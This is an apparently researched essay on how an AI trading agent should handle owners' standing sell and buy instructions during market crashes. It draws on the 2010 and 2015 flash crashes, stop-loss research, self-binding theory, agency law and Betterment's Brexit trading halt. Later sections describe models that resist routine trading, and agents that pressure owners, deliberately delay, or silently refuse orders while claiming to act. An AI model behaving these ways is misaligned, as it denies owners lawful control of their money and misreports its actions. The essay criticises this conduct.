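In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes. Within two weeks, staff at the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reported that about 86% of securities had stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, but that some of the others had briefly become almost worthless (*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 2010). Bids for the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

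Diversified funds were not safe either. A Vanguard fund that tracks the whole American share market traded at 15 cents at 2:55 p.m., when the wider market was already recovering. The only bids left at such prices were "stub quotes", which dealers never expect anyone to accept but post because a rule requires them to always quote a price. More than three million shares in exchange-traded funds sold at losses of at least 90%, for about $500,000 altogether, or roughly 15 cents each.

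Stop orders appear to have played a limited part in the most extreme trades. The regulators' staff found that short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares, accounted for about 70% of sales to stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m. and about 90% in the next five minutes. A private owner's stop order normally sells shares the owner already has, so it would not be among these short sales. The staff did suspect that stop orders had set off a chain reaction in some shares, but they were still investigating this.

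The futures market had a safeguard against this sort of chain reaction. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's system calculated that the latest price would set off a series of stop orders in the main S&P 500 futures contract, which would push the price outside a preset range. The system paused trading for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. This doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but it fits the staff's conclusion that the shortage of buyers was severe and very brief.

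Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. level. Many other trades at badly depressed prices stood, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. An owner who sold at one cent therefore got the shares back, but one who sold at half price did not. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the SEC also approved a five-minute halt for any share that moved 10% within five minutes. The limit up/limit down bands later replaced this halt.

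### What happened on 24 August 2015

The bands had their first severe market-wide test on 24 August 2015. This time the fall began before the market opened, and much of it reflected real selling around the world. The broad market opened about 5% down, lost another 2% and recovered fairly quickly. But in the first 15 minutes, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded over 10% below their previous close, according to CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016).

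Stacey Cunningham of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) told the SEC committee that its markets received six times the usual number of market orders in the first half-hour, while the number of shares offered or sought at the best prices fell by 35% for its hundred largest stocks. SEC staff had examined the auctions that reopened trading in halted funds on Arca, the NYSE's sister exchange. They found that more than 90% of the large imbalances between buyers and sellers came from market orders while prices were falling, and more than 90% came from orders with a limit price once prices turned up.

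These figures do not separate activated stop orders from ordinary market orders, and the staff had not yet traced who sent the orders. Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* reports that many speakers at the meeting nonetheless blamed market orders for much of the trouble. Dennis Dick, a trader who spoke for CFA Institute, disagreed. He considered stop orders a symptom of thin liquidity, which he attributed partly to the growth of trading away from public exchanges. A committee member from Citadel Securities, which handles a lot of that trading, rejected almost all of his analysis.

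Owners lost money whichever explanation was right. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes an adviser whose stop orders were meant to limit losses to 15% but ended in losses of 30%. The 1,278 trading halts did not prevent this. SEC staff found that more than half happened while the market was recovering, so some may have hindered the recovery.

### How exchanges and brokers responded

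The NYSE stopped accepting stop orders, a change it listed in *Strengthening U.S. equity* alongside longer halts when orders are badly unbalanced. Many investors objected, but the practical effect was small because brokers hold most stop orders in their own systems and send them to an exchange only when they activate.

FINRA therefore turned to the brokers. It did not ask them to abolish stop orders, but suggested several safeguards:

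- Make the stop-limit order the default, so that customers have to choose a stop order without a limit deliberately.
- Prevent stop orders from activating around the open and close of trading.
- Let orders expire after, say, 90 days, and warn customers so that they can set a new price.

Brokers have mostly relied on warnings. Interactive Brokers' *Additional Information Regarding the Use of Stop Orders* tells customers that a sale may execute at a price very far from the trigger price. RBC Wealth Management's *Risks of Using Stop Orders* (2023) suggests that investors consider avoiding stop orders. Schwab's Brown defended stop orders in 2016 as useful to people who cannot watch the market all day, and preferred reminding customers to review their orders.

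An AI agent could apply all of FINRA's suggestions to a conditional order written in plain English. The expiry date may be the most useful, because it means forgotten instructions can lapse before a crash. If the owner in the opening case had confirmed the 5% rule a month earlier, the agent would have much less reason to doubt it at noon.

### When a sell rule helps and when it costs

A sell rule can work exactly as intended and still be a bad idea. Kaminski and Lo compare an investor who always holds shares with one who moves to a safe asset after a set loss and returns after a set gain. They call the difference in expected return the stopping premium:

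stopping premium = share of time out of the market × (return on the safe asset − expected return on shares during that time)

If past prices contain no information about future ones, a pattern known as a random walk, the premium is always negative, because the investor spends some time in an asset that earns less. Suppose shares are expected to return 7% a year and cash 3%, and the rule keeps the investor in cash a quarter of the time. The rule then costs a quarter of the four-percentage-point difference, or about $1,000 a year on $100,000.

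The result can change if prices trend, so that a bad month tends to lead to another. Kaminski and Lo represent this with a number, ρ, which is the fraction of one period's surprise that carries over into the next. With reasonable settings, the rule raises expected returns if

ρ ≥ π / σ

where π is the extra return that shares are expected to earn over the safe asset and σ is their volatility, both measured over the same period as ρ. With an extra return of 4% a year and volatility of 16%, the monthly threshold is about 0.07. A month in which shares did ten points worse than average would have to lower the next month's expected return by at least 0.7 points. If falls tend to reverse instead, ρ is negative and the rule costs even more than under a random walk, because the investor misses the rebound.

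Many people use sell rules because they fear a lasting change in the market. Kaminski and Lo also model this, with prices that switch between good and bad periods. A rule can then help only if shares return less than the safe asset in bad periods and the rule is right often enough. Suppose shares return 12% a year in good periods and lose 12% in bad ones, while cash earns 3%. The rule helps if more than 37.5% of the time spent in cash falls in bad periods. Someone who expects worse bad periods can accept a less accurate rule.

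Kaminski and Lo tested many stop-loss rules on S&P 500 futures from 1993 to 2011. Rules that reacted to losses over a few days mostly lowered returns. Rules that used periods longer than a month did better, and one raised the return by 1.5% while reducing volatility. But they left out trading costs and assumed the money moved into government bonds, which did well after long losses in shares, so a private owner who sells into cash might gain less.

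The owner's 5% rule reacts to a single day's loss, so it looks more like the versions that cost money. It also lacks a condition for buying back in, and Elkind and colleagues note that a stop-loss strategy can beat holding only if the investor eventually returns to the market. Still, an owner may reasonably accept a lower return for protection against large losses. In a thesis on American shares, Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules earned less on average than an optimised benchmark portfolio but reduced the risk of such losses, especially in falling markets.

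This evidence doesn't give the agent a reason to ignore the rule at noon. The research compares having a rule with not having one over many years, so it cannot show whether today's fall will continue. As Advisor Perspectives (2025) notes, a sale may come just before the rebound. But if the agent sold only when it expected a further fall, it would be following its own forecast rather than the owner's rule. The agent should use this evidence when the owner is writing the instruction. It could then explain the likely cost, suggest a longer period than one day, and ask when the owner would want to buy back.

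### Instructions to buy during a crash

Some instructions require the agent to buy as prices fall. The most common is to rebalance, which means restoring a planned mix of investments, as robo-advisers do. Suppose the owner has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds and has asked for a constant 60/40 split. After shares fall 20%, the agent has to sell $4,800 of bonds and buy shares with the money, which brings the shares to $52,800, or 60% of the $88,000 total.

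| What shares do next | Portfolio if the agent rebalanced | Portfolio if it did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Return to their old price | $101,200 | $100,000 |
| Fall another 20% | $77,440 | $78,400 |

Rebalancing therefore does better when market falls reverse and worse when they continue, which is the opposite of a sell rule. The amounts are also fairly small, because the agent trades only enough to restore the mix.

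An agent that skips rebalancing because the market looks frightening abandons the plan when it is hardest to follow. The share purchase is seldom urgent, though, so unless the owner has specified a time, the agent can wait for a trading halt to end or use a limit order and still follow the instruction. A better reason to hold back is that the owner has said they need the bonds. If the owner lost their job last week and told the agent they would be living off the bonds, selling them to buy shares would defeat a more important purpose.

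An owner can also give instructions that conflict. If the owner has set both a 60/40 target and a rule to sell half the shares after a 5% loss, an agent that follows both literally would sell the shares and then buy them back to restore the mix. The sell rule is more specific, so the agent should probably follow it and suspend rebalancing until the owner chooses a new target. Ideally, the agent would have noticed the conflict when the owner wrote the second instruction.

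Automatic monthly purchases are an easier case. Suppose an owner invests $500 a month in a fund whose shares cost $100, then $80 for two months, then $100 again. The four purchases buy 22.5 shares. If the agent skips the two cheap months and invests the saved $1,000 in the fourth month, the owner gets only 20 shares for the same $2,000. Skipping would have helped if the price had kept falling, but again the agent would need a forecast to know that, and the owner chose regular purchases to avoid relying on forecasts.

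### A test for cases the owner did not foresee

An agent needs a way to tell an instruction that is merely uncomfortable to follow from one that no longer fits the situation. A workable test has two parts. The agent must be able to point to a specific fact that someone else could check and that the owner neither described nor took for granted. Because of that fact, following the instruction must defeat the owner's purpose in giving it. A forecast that prices will recover does not meet this test, and neither does the size of a fall that the instruction already covers.

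| Instruction | Event | Unforeseen case? |
|---|---|---|
| Sell half if the account loses 5% in a day | The whole market falls 7% | No, the rule covers large falls |
| Sell half if the account loses 5% in a day | One price feed shows $93 and two others show $99 | Yes, the loss may not exist |
| Sell if the share price falls 10% | The company splits each $100 share into two $50 shares | Yes, the owner has lost nothing |
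| Sell if the share price falls 10% | The only remaining bid is one cent | Yes, the sale would protect no money |
| Buy $500 of the fund every month | The fund falls 20% | No, regular buying includes bad months |

In the opening case, the agent should sell. The trading halt is unusual, but it is the exchanges' standard response to a fall this large, so the rule still applies. The $92 price is also in line with the market. The answer would change if the fund reopened at $65 while the shares it holds were down only 8%, because the sale would then give away nearly a third of their value.

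That comparison would have helped on 24 August 2015, when many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, but it would have been hard to make. Hubert De Jesus of the fund manager BlackRock told the SEC committee that delayed openings and halts had obscured the prices of those shares, so even professional traders struggled to value the funds. An agent might also be unable to establish the fact that the test requires.

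When an instruction fails the test, the agent should depart from it as little as possible. If the only bid is one cent, it can replace the market order with a limit order, which keeps the owner's decision to sell but prevents a sale at an absurd price. It has no reason to cancel the instruction, let alone buy more.

One objection is that this test gives the agent too much discretion. Every crash is new in some way, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision. It could have argued in 2020 that the owner had not foreseen a pandemic, and in April 2025 that the owner had not foreseen the tariffs. Owners often don't state the purpose of an instruction, so the agent may also have to guess it. An owner who wanted a dependable rule could then not rely on the agent to follow it.

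The second part of the test excludes the pandemic and the tariffs, because a rule that limits losses serves its purpose whatever caused them. But it is hard to apply to bids between the extremes. If the stop is at $45, a bid of $44 is clearly acceptable and a bid of one cent is clearly absurd, but a bid of $37 could be either. Some owners would want to sell at $37 and others would be horrified. The agent can't tell from the words "sell if it falls 10%" which kind of owner wrote them.

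The best approach is to reduce how often the agent has to judge whether the owner foresaw a situation. When the owner writes a conditional order, the agent can ask for the lowest acceptable price, require a second price feed to confirm a loss and set a date for renewing the instruction. These terms become part of the order, where the owner can read them. A 2021 FINRA notice gives brokers similar guidance. According to National Law Review's *FINRA Issues Pointed Regulatory Notice on Order Handling and Liquidity Management*, a broker with special procedures for extreme markets should tell customers about them beforehand, including what might trigger them. Outside those agreed exceptions, an agent that is unsure whether the owner foresaw the situation should carry out the instruction.

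Simple exceptions like these protect one owner from a bad price, but they do not prevent thousands of stop orders from activating together, as happened in Wang and Saxena's simulation. A price limit on every order would at least keep those orders from selling at lower and lower prices as the market falls.

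## When the owner orders a sale in the middle of the panic

An owner may contradict a standing instruction while prices are falling. Suppose another owner has the same 1,000 shares and told the agent in January, "Do not let me sell in a crash." One afternoon in November, the fund has dropped from $100 to $92, and the owner writes, "Sell everything now." The January message justifies a warning but not a refusal, so the agent should remind the owner of it, explain what the sale would mean, and sell if the owner still wants to.

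### The argument for the January instruction

The January message is an attempt at self-binding, in which people try to restrict their own later choices. In the usual example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the crew must ignore him if he begs for release. The economist Thomas Schelling quotes Homer's account at the start of *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980). In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, and the agent faces the same question about its owner in November.

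One reason to follow the January instruction is that the owner expected to want to sell and decided in advance that the agent should disregard the wish. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mood. Someone who books a ski trip in summer wants to satisfy the preferences they will have in winter, while someone who asks for a hotel room without a television wants to frustrate the preferences they will have that evening. Schelling includes panic among the situations in which people try to frustrate their own later preferences. However, an owner who foresaw a crash may not have foreseen this one, or what else would be happening in their life by November.

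The argument also assumes that the owner judged better when calm. Schelling examines that assumption through a film of *Moby Dick*, in which Captain Ahab begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith cauterise the stump of his leg. They hold him down anyway, and he later shows no sign of resenting it. Schelling first thought this an easy case, but began to doubt it because it is easy to be brave about a hot iron when you aren't about to be burned. Similarly, an owner can be brave about a crash while the market is calm. Schelling concludes that the calm self and the suffering self may both be authentic, and that an outsider who chooses between them is taking sides.

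Another premise is that the consequences of a sale outlast the fear. The owner may be frightened for only a day, but if they sell, they may stay out of the market for years and miss a recovery. That is a good reason to give the January message extra weight if the owner is frightened, but the agent doesn't know whether they are.

The owner may also have put more money into shares because the agent had accepted the January instruction. Schelling observes that people who promise to restrain a drunken friend usually feel bound to the sober one, who will ask the next day what happened. An agent that sold without mentioning the instruction would similarly let down the owner who gave it. But the agent keeps part of its promise by clearly reminding the owner, and a person who received a promise can normally release whoever made it from the rest.

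*Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) reports that behavioural economists typically measure welfare by the preferences a person had at the start, which critics call unfair to the person's later selves. The paper shows that the two sides can agree if a problem has enough decision points, sometimes as few as three. This may be reassuring for a plan that someone revisits every month, such as saving from a salary, but it helps less with a single order to sell everything.

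### The argument for the November order

The simplest reason to sell is that the money belongs to the owner, who will live with the result and is entitled to make decisions that an adviser considers foolish. The January message was the owner's decision too, but after a reminder in November, the owner can weigh the old reasons against a situation they could only imagine in January. Without the reminder, they may have forgotten what they wrote.

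The owner's circumstances may also have changed. Schelling imagines a smoker who agrees to pay a penalty for smoking and then learns that they are terminally ill, which leaves little reason to quit. By November, the owner may have lost a job or received a diagnosis. They could have listed exceptions in January, such as a large medical bill, but nobody can think of them all.

Finally, the agent cannot reliably tell whether the owner is acting on fear or on new information. "Sell everything now" could come from someone who has just read a frightening headline or just learned that their employer is closing. The agent can ask, and it can look for clues such as whether the owner mentions an expense, but it will still sometimes be wrong. A wrong refusal can cost as much as a wrong sale. If the agent sells at $92 and the fund closes at $98, the proceeds will buy back only 938 shares. If it refuses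 and the fund falls to $80, the owner loses $12,000 that selling would have saved.

The case for following the owner's January instructions over the order to sell would be much stronger if an agent could recognise panic with near certainty. When the agent has only a three-word order and a trading history to go on, it should give the owner the final say.

### Why a stubborn agent cannot bind its owner

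The law treats human agents the same way. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, published by the American Law Institute, a principal can revoke an agent's authority whatever the two agreed beforehand. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The 2010 text of the California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* provisions has a similar rule. The owner in November is changing an instruction rather than dismissing the agent, but someone who can dismiss an agent can also change its instructions. That would be true even if the owner had written "this instruction is irrevocable" in January.

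There is an exception for a power that somebody holds as security. For example, a lender may have the right to sell a borrower's shares if the borrower doesn't repay, and the borrower cannot cancel that right by changing their mind, because it protects the lender's own interest. An AI agent that only manages the owner's money has no such interest.

Schelling argues that the law does little to enforce promises to oneself because a contract needs another party who wants it kept. A health resort can become such a party by agreeing to charge nothing unless it keeps a guest until they have lost weight, but it still cannot lock the door when the guest asks to leave. People also cannot easily arrange for a bank to reject cheques they write on impulse, unless they can prove a recognised form of mental incompetence.

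A refusal would also be ineffective, because the owner can disconnect the agent and sell in the broker's app. By the philosopher Jon Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) summarises it, people commit themselves when they act now in a way that leaves them fewer options later. The January message removes none of the owner's options, so by that definition it is only a request.

Owners who want to bind themselves need something outside the agent. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists several methods, including removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and delaying access to it. Schelling describes delay as the law's main protection against impulsive decisions, since an impulse may last long enough to complete a transaction but fade before a waiting period ends. Other people can also help, for instance by holding the money.

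| Arrangement made in January | What the owner can do in November | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has instructions to refuse | Overrule the agent, or sell in the app | The price falls while they argue |
| The broker delays large sales by a day | Sell a day later | The price falls during the delay |
| A sister must approve large sales | Sell if she agrees | She is unreachable or has interests of her own |
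| An independent trustee controls the money | Ask the trustee to sell | The trustee refuses when the owner has a good reason |

The delay would have to cover orders the owner places by hand, and switching it off would also have to take a day, or a frightened owner could get around it in a minute. It would also need an exception for emergencies, though Schelling warns that people may abuse such an exception to escape the commitment. Letting the sister waive the delay might solve this. Any such arrangement should be the owner's own idea. Schelling's strongest objection to enforceable vows is that employers, judges and others could pressure people into making them. A broker could do the same by offering better terms to customers who accept a delay.

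### What human advisers do

A client who phones an adviser during a crash and says "sell everything" may be giving an order or asking for reassurance. A careful adviser first finds out which, because a client who only wanted to talk will be furious to learn that the shares have been sold. The adviser then asks why the client wants to sell, gives an honest opinion, and explains the likely consequences, including tax. The adviser may suggest selling only part of the portfolio or waiting until the next day.

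If the client still wants to sell, the adviser confirms which accounts the order covers, how much to sell and how long the money should stay in cash. The adviser records the conversation and may ask the client to sign a letter acknowledging that the sale goes against advice. The adviser then places the order, provided it is lawful and the client is able to make decisions. Afterwards, the adviser can consider whether to keep working with a client who does this in every downturn.

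An AI agent can do most of this in one message, and its log can replace the signed letter. For example, it could write, "In January you asked me not to let you sell in a crash. Selling all 1,000 shares now would bring in about $92,000, and you could miss a recovery if you don't buy back in. I can sell everything, sell part, or wait until tomorrow. If you confirm the sale, I'll sell straight away."

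Many investment professionals oppose stronger intervention. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) reports a poll taken after the robo-adviser Betterment suspended its clients' trades for a morning. Of 644 readers, 66% said advisers should never limit clients' trading in response to market events without permission. Another 19% would allow it in the client's best interest, and 15% in extraordinary situations. The January message is a form of permission, so the poll is weaker evidence against a delay the owner chose than against restrictions an agent imposes on its own.

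### Holds for suspected exploitation

FINRA's Rule 2165 allows American brokers to temporarily hold a customer's withdrawal or trade if they reasonably believe that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The broker must begin an internal review immediately. The hold can last up to 15 business days, and the broker can extend it in some circumstances.

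This exception is narrow. A 70-year-old who sells everything because the market has fallen 8% may be making a mistake, but that alone is not a sign of exploitation. The rule also gives the power to the broker, so an agent that sees warning signs should pass them to the broker's staff, who can phone the customer or someone the customer has named as a trusted contact.

### Do warnings, previews and delays work?

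There is little evidence that a message can change an investor's mind during a crash. The most relevant figures come from Dan Egan of Betterment, as reported in The Waiter's Pad's *Dan Egan* (2017). He said that a pop-up notice, shown during one market crisis only to customers who logged in, reduced "bad behaviors" by about 15% and increased deposits by about 10%. The account doesn't define those behaviours or describe a control group, and Egan acknowledged that the notice had not solved the problem.

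Even so, a brief warning is probably worth having because it does so little harm. If a warning had worked as well in October 2008 as Egan's notice apparently did, it would have stopped about five of the 31 panic sales per 10,000 households that Elkind and colleagues counted that month. The other 26 households would have lost a few seconds, and the thousands who were not trying to sell would not have seen a message that might alarm them.

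Before customers withdraw money or change their mix of investments, Betterment also shows them an estimate of the tax they would owe. *How Tax Impact Preview Works* says the aim is to put a dollar cost on knee-jerk reactions. In its example, a $10,000 investment has gained $1,000. Selling within a year costs $400 in tax at a 40% rate, while selling later costs $200 at 20%.

A reader commenting on RIABiz's *Betterment's bad news play at getting in good with RIAs and investors* (2014) mentions that 94% of people who saw the tax preview did not go ahead, and questions whether that is a good thing. The figure is weak evidence because it has no comparison group and may include many people who were only curious about their tax bill.

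A tax preview is also a poor test of whether a sale is wise. If the owner bought the 1,000 shares long ago at $60, selling at $92 produces a $32,000 gain and, at the 20% rate, a $6,400 tax bill. An owner who bought recently at $100 would have a loss and owe no tax on the sale. The preview would discourage the first owner much more than the second, regardless of which one was panicking. An agent should still mention a large tax bill, because the owner may have overlooked it.

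Owners may also be less likely to sell in a panic if they chose their investments themselves. Zokaei Ashtiani describes an experiment in which 219 people invested imaginary money and then imagined a 20% fall. Among those who had received a ready-made portfolio, 31% chose to sell risky investments, compared with 10% of those who had picked their own regional funds. Reminding owners of a plan they wrote themselves might therefore work better than giving them the agent's opinion, but the experiment did not test reminders, and nobody in it could lose real money.

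The case for a delay rests mainly on psychology. In *Explaining social behavior*, Elster argues that emotions tend to fade quickly, so any obstacle to acting on them immediately could help. Elster adds that people rarely impose delays on themselves to counter passion, perhaps because they lack the technology. A brokerage account with a waiting period could provide it. But we can't tell from this reasoning how many investors would cancel a sale after a night's sleep, or how much the others would lose while they waited.

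### Models that resist orders

Some models already resist trading, though not necessarily for good reasons. On Robinhood's earnings call in July 2026, its chief executive, Vladimir Tenev, said that models were often unfamiliar with being used for trading, that "sometimes they'll fight you", and that customers then had to work hard to get a model to do what they wanted. He described this and the difficulty of connecting an outside agent as two sources of friction that the company was trying to remove (Robinhood, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

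Tenev gave no figures and did not mention crashes. The remark seems to describe a general reluctance to trade, which would be a poor safeguard. If a model hesitates as much over buying $200 of Ford shares as over selling someone's life savings, the owner learns nothing useful from its hesitation. Customers would learn to talk the model into trading on ordinary days and would do the same in a crash.

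Robinhood has good reason to fix this, but it also earns money when customers trade, so it has an incentive to remove useful objections along with the useless ones. A better aim would be a model that places routine orders without objecting, objects once when an order conflicts with something the owner has said, and then complies. Tenev did not say whether Robinhood's changes would keep that one objection.

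### Advice, pressure and hidden refusal

An honest warning gives the owner the relevant facts and leaves the decision to them. In November, the agent should mention the January message, the likely proceeds, any large tax bill and the risk of missing a recovery. It should also say that prices may keep falling. Describing only the 2020 rebound would mislead the owner, because some households that sold early in the financial crisis avoided large losses.

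Advice becomes pressure when the agent tries to make the owner give up on the sale, for example by repeating the warning after every reply, exaggerating the likely loss or making the sell option hard to find. Small features of a trading app can have large effects. In a randomised trial with the Ontario Securities Commission, the Behavioural Insights Team found that giving investors nominal points for buying or selling increased trading by almost 40%. The points encouraged trading, but a designer could use similar methods to discourage a sale, and the owner might not notice.

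Deliberate delay is harder to detect. An agent could ask unnecessary questions, or spread the order over the afternoon in the hope that prices recover. Dividing a large order is sometimes legitimate, but the agent should tell the owner about the plan and be able to explain how it helps carry out the sale.

Silent refusal is the worst of these. Suppose the agent replies "I'll take care of it" but places no order, and the fund closes at $88. The owner has lost another $4,000 while believing the money was safe in cash, and may already have promised it to someone. If an agent will not place an order, it must say so immediately and explain how the owner can place it in the app. Under the Restatement, a human agent may give up their authority, but the principal must have notice. Open refusal would still be wrong in the November case, because the order is lawful and clear, but the owner could then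 place the order themselves.

### Harder versions of the case

Suppose the owner is retired and needs $30,000 to live on next year. The January message was meant to prevent a panicked sale, but this sale would pay for living expenses. Selling 327 shares at $92 would raise enough, so the agent should point out that the owner can keep the other 673. If the owner still wants to sell everything, the agent should do it.

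In an account with borrowed money, even a short delay can be dangerous. Suppose the owner bought the 1,000 shares at $100 with $50,000 of their own money and a $50,000 loan, and the broker can sell if the owner's share of the account falls below 40%. At $92, the owner's share is $42,000 out of $92,000, or about 46%. The broker could start selling once the price dropped below about $83. The January message cannot prevent this, because the broker has the right to sell to protect the loan. The agent should keep its warning to a sentence and should not suggest waiting until tomorrow. It could mention that selling 544 shares would repay the loan and leave the owner with 456 free of debt, but it should be ready to sell all 1,000.

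The agent should respond differently if it sees signs of fraud, because the order may not reflect the owner's wishes. The message might come from an unfamiliar device, or the owner might mention a caller who says the savings must move to a "safe account" today. The agent should not act until the broker has confirmed who is giving the order and whether someone is directing them. In the meantime, it should refuse to help with any transfer, which is usually more dangerous than a sale because a sale leaves the money in the account. It should also tell the owner that it has asked the broker's staff to step in.

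The decision is harder when the owner seems confused but there is no sign of fraud. The owner might ask three times whether the shares have been sold, or seem not to know what the account is for. Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity does not end a human agent's authority until the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. An AI agent cannot diagnose dementia from a few messages, but it can ask the owner to describe in their own words what they want to sell and why. If the answer makes no sense, it should refer the order to a person at the broker. Bad spelling and strong language during a crash are not enough to justify a referral.

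In the last version, the owner reads the warning and replies, "I know what I said in January. Sell it all." The agent should comply without a second warning or more questions. If the owner arranged a waiting period with the broker, the agent should say when the sale can go ahead and submit the order for that time. Otherwise it should sell immediately at the best price it can reasonably get, then report what it sold and for how much. It should wait for a calmer day to raise the question of buying back, and also ask then whether the owner wants to keep the January instruction, since an owner who has overruled it once may prefer a smaller holding of shares or a delay that the broker enforces.

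## Pausing, and asking the owner

An agent that is unsure whether to carry out an instruction can pause or ask the owner, but neither is automatically safe. It should generally ask if it has a real reason to doubt what the owner wants and a short wait would do little harm. It should also tell the owner what it will do if no reply comes.

### Four things called a pause

Suppose an owner has 1,000 shares in a fund that has dropped to $93. The owner has placed a stop order with the broker to sell 200 of them at $90, and has told the agent to buy $500 of the fund on the first of every month, which happens to be today. If the agent "pauses", that could mean any of these:

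| What the pause does | Effect on this account | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no new decisions | The stop order and the monthly purchase both go ahead | An old order executes at a terrible price |
| The agent cancels waiting orders | The stop order disappears | The fund falls to $80 and the owner still has all 1,000 shares |
| The agent suspends standing orders | The agent skips the monthly purchase | The owner misses a cheap purchase they had planned |
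| The broker blocks the owner's own orders | The owner cannot trade, even by hand in the app | The owner cannot get at the money |

An agent can stop making new decisions without special permission, unless an instruction requires a trade. It can also cancel an order it placed on its own initiative if it no longer thinks the order is wise. But the owner placed the stop order for protection, so cancelling it could do more harm than leaving it in place. Suspending the monthly purchase disobeys an instruction, unless the owner agreed to such suspensions beforehand.

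Blocking the owner's own orders is much more serious. An agent should never seek a block just because it thinks the owner is panicking. The ten-minute freeze that limited the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation stopped only the agents' new orders, so owners could still have sold by hand.

### Betterment's halt after the Brexit vote

The best-known pause by an automated adviser took place on 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Betterment, which then managed $4.8 billion, placed no trades until shortly before noon, more than two hours after American markets opened. According to Reuters' *Robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*, the market had its largest sell-off in ten months that day.

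American Banker's *Robo Adviser's Brexit Trading Freeze Backfires* describes how Betterment's staff made the decision. They watched American share futures and European markets fall overnight and expected a chaotic opening. The company already avoided trading in the first half-hour of every day, so they extended that wait. They monitored the gap between buying and selling prices for the funds Betterment used, and checked whether the usual professional traders had returned and whether prices had stopped swinging sharply. At about 11:45 they judged conditions normal and processed all the waiting transactions.

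Betterment defended its trading halt after the Brexit vote as a prudent decision by a fiduciary. Its spokesman, Joe Ziemer, said critics were treating the company as a day-trading platform when it was a "discretionary adviser" (InvestmentNews, *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy*, 2016). He also said the company's daily half-hour trading delay had let clients avoid the worst of the August 2015 crash (ThinkAdvisor, *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote*, 2016).

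The gap between buying and selling prices was a good reason to wait, because a wide gap costs money whichever way the market moves next. If the gap widens from 2 cents to 50 cents, someone who sells 500 shares receives about $120 less, assuming the midpoint between the two prices stays the same. But Betterment's competitors saw no need to stop trading. Wealthfront considered trading orderly. Mike Sha, SigFig's chief executive, thought a halt was justified only when trades were not executing properly, and said that was not happening that day. The financial planner Michael Kitces pointed out that most of the selling had happened in the first half-hour, after which the market was flat.

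Critics also objected that people could not get at their own money. Aaron Klein, who ran a risk-analysis firm, found the halt defensible for private clients who had hired Betterment to manage their investments. He thought it much harder to justify for the financial advisers who used Betterment's platform to trade for their own clients, since they had hired the company only to execute their decisions. The halt also blocked anyone who wanted to buy at the lower prices. Vanguard, by contrast, let its advised clients trade, but they had to phone an adviser first. The adviser would try to calm a rattled client, but would place the trade if the client insisted.

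Betterment disclosed the halt poorly. Its client agreement warned that access might be limited when markets were volatile but did not specify what would start or end a halt, as CFA Institute noted. Betterment emailed the advisers that morning but told its private clients nothing. Ziemer explained that these clients relied on the company to make day-to-day decisions for them. Jon Stein, the chief executive, later told CNBC that the only thing to do differently would be to put a notification in the app (Shidler, 2016, *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading*).

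The Massachusetts securities regulator also objected to the unequal treatment, but not to the halt itself. In a letter dated 14 September 2016, it asked Betterment to change its communications so that private and institutional clients were treated equally, and to send a copy of the new practices by the end of the month (ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment Played Favorites With Clients* (2016)). SEC staff issued guidance on disclosing such halts five months later.

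An AI agent could use Betterment's three checks to decide when to place a market order, since they concern the quality of the trade and don't require a forecast. It should avoid Betterment's other choices. The agent should tell the owner in advance what could trigger a delay, notify them as soon as one starts, and let them overrule it.

### When doing nothing is costly

Several advisers said that Betterment's halt had not affected their clients, who were investing for the long term. A pause can be much more expensive for an owner with a loan, an expiring contract or a bill to pay.

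When an owner has borrowed from the broker to invest, falling prices can leave the owner's stake in the account too small. The broker can then demand more money, which is known as a margin call, or sell the shares, usually without waiting for the owner to respond. Even if the agent pauses, the broker may sell at a time and price that suit the broker.

An option is a right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose an owner has the right to buy 100 shares at $90, the shares trade at $92, and the option expires at today's close. Selling the option now would bring in about $200. If the agent pauses and the shares close at $89, the option is worthless. If they close at $91, American brokers normally exercise the option automatically, and the owner has to pay $9,000 for shares they may not want.

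Suppose an owner has to pay a $30,000 deposit on a house on Friday. American share sales settle in one business day, and a bank transfer may take another day or more, so the agent should probably sell by Tuesday or Wednesday. At $92 a share, it has to sell 327 shares. If it waits and the price drops to $85, it has to sell 353, and if it waits until Thursday, the owner may miss the payment.

The agent can know about the loan, the option and any large upcoming expenses before a crash. The loan and the option appear in the account, and the agent can ask about the expenses when the owner first writes the instructions.

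### What a short delay costs

For an owner with no loan and no deadline, a short delay before selling makes very little difference on average. Suppose the agent is about to sell 500 shares at $92, for $46,000, and waits ten minutes. If the shares return 7% a year, the owner gains an average of about 33 cents by waiting ten minutes during trading hours.

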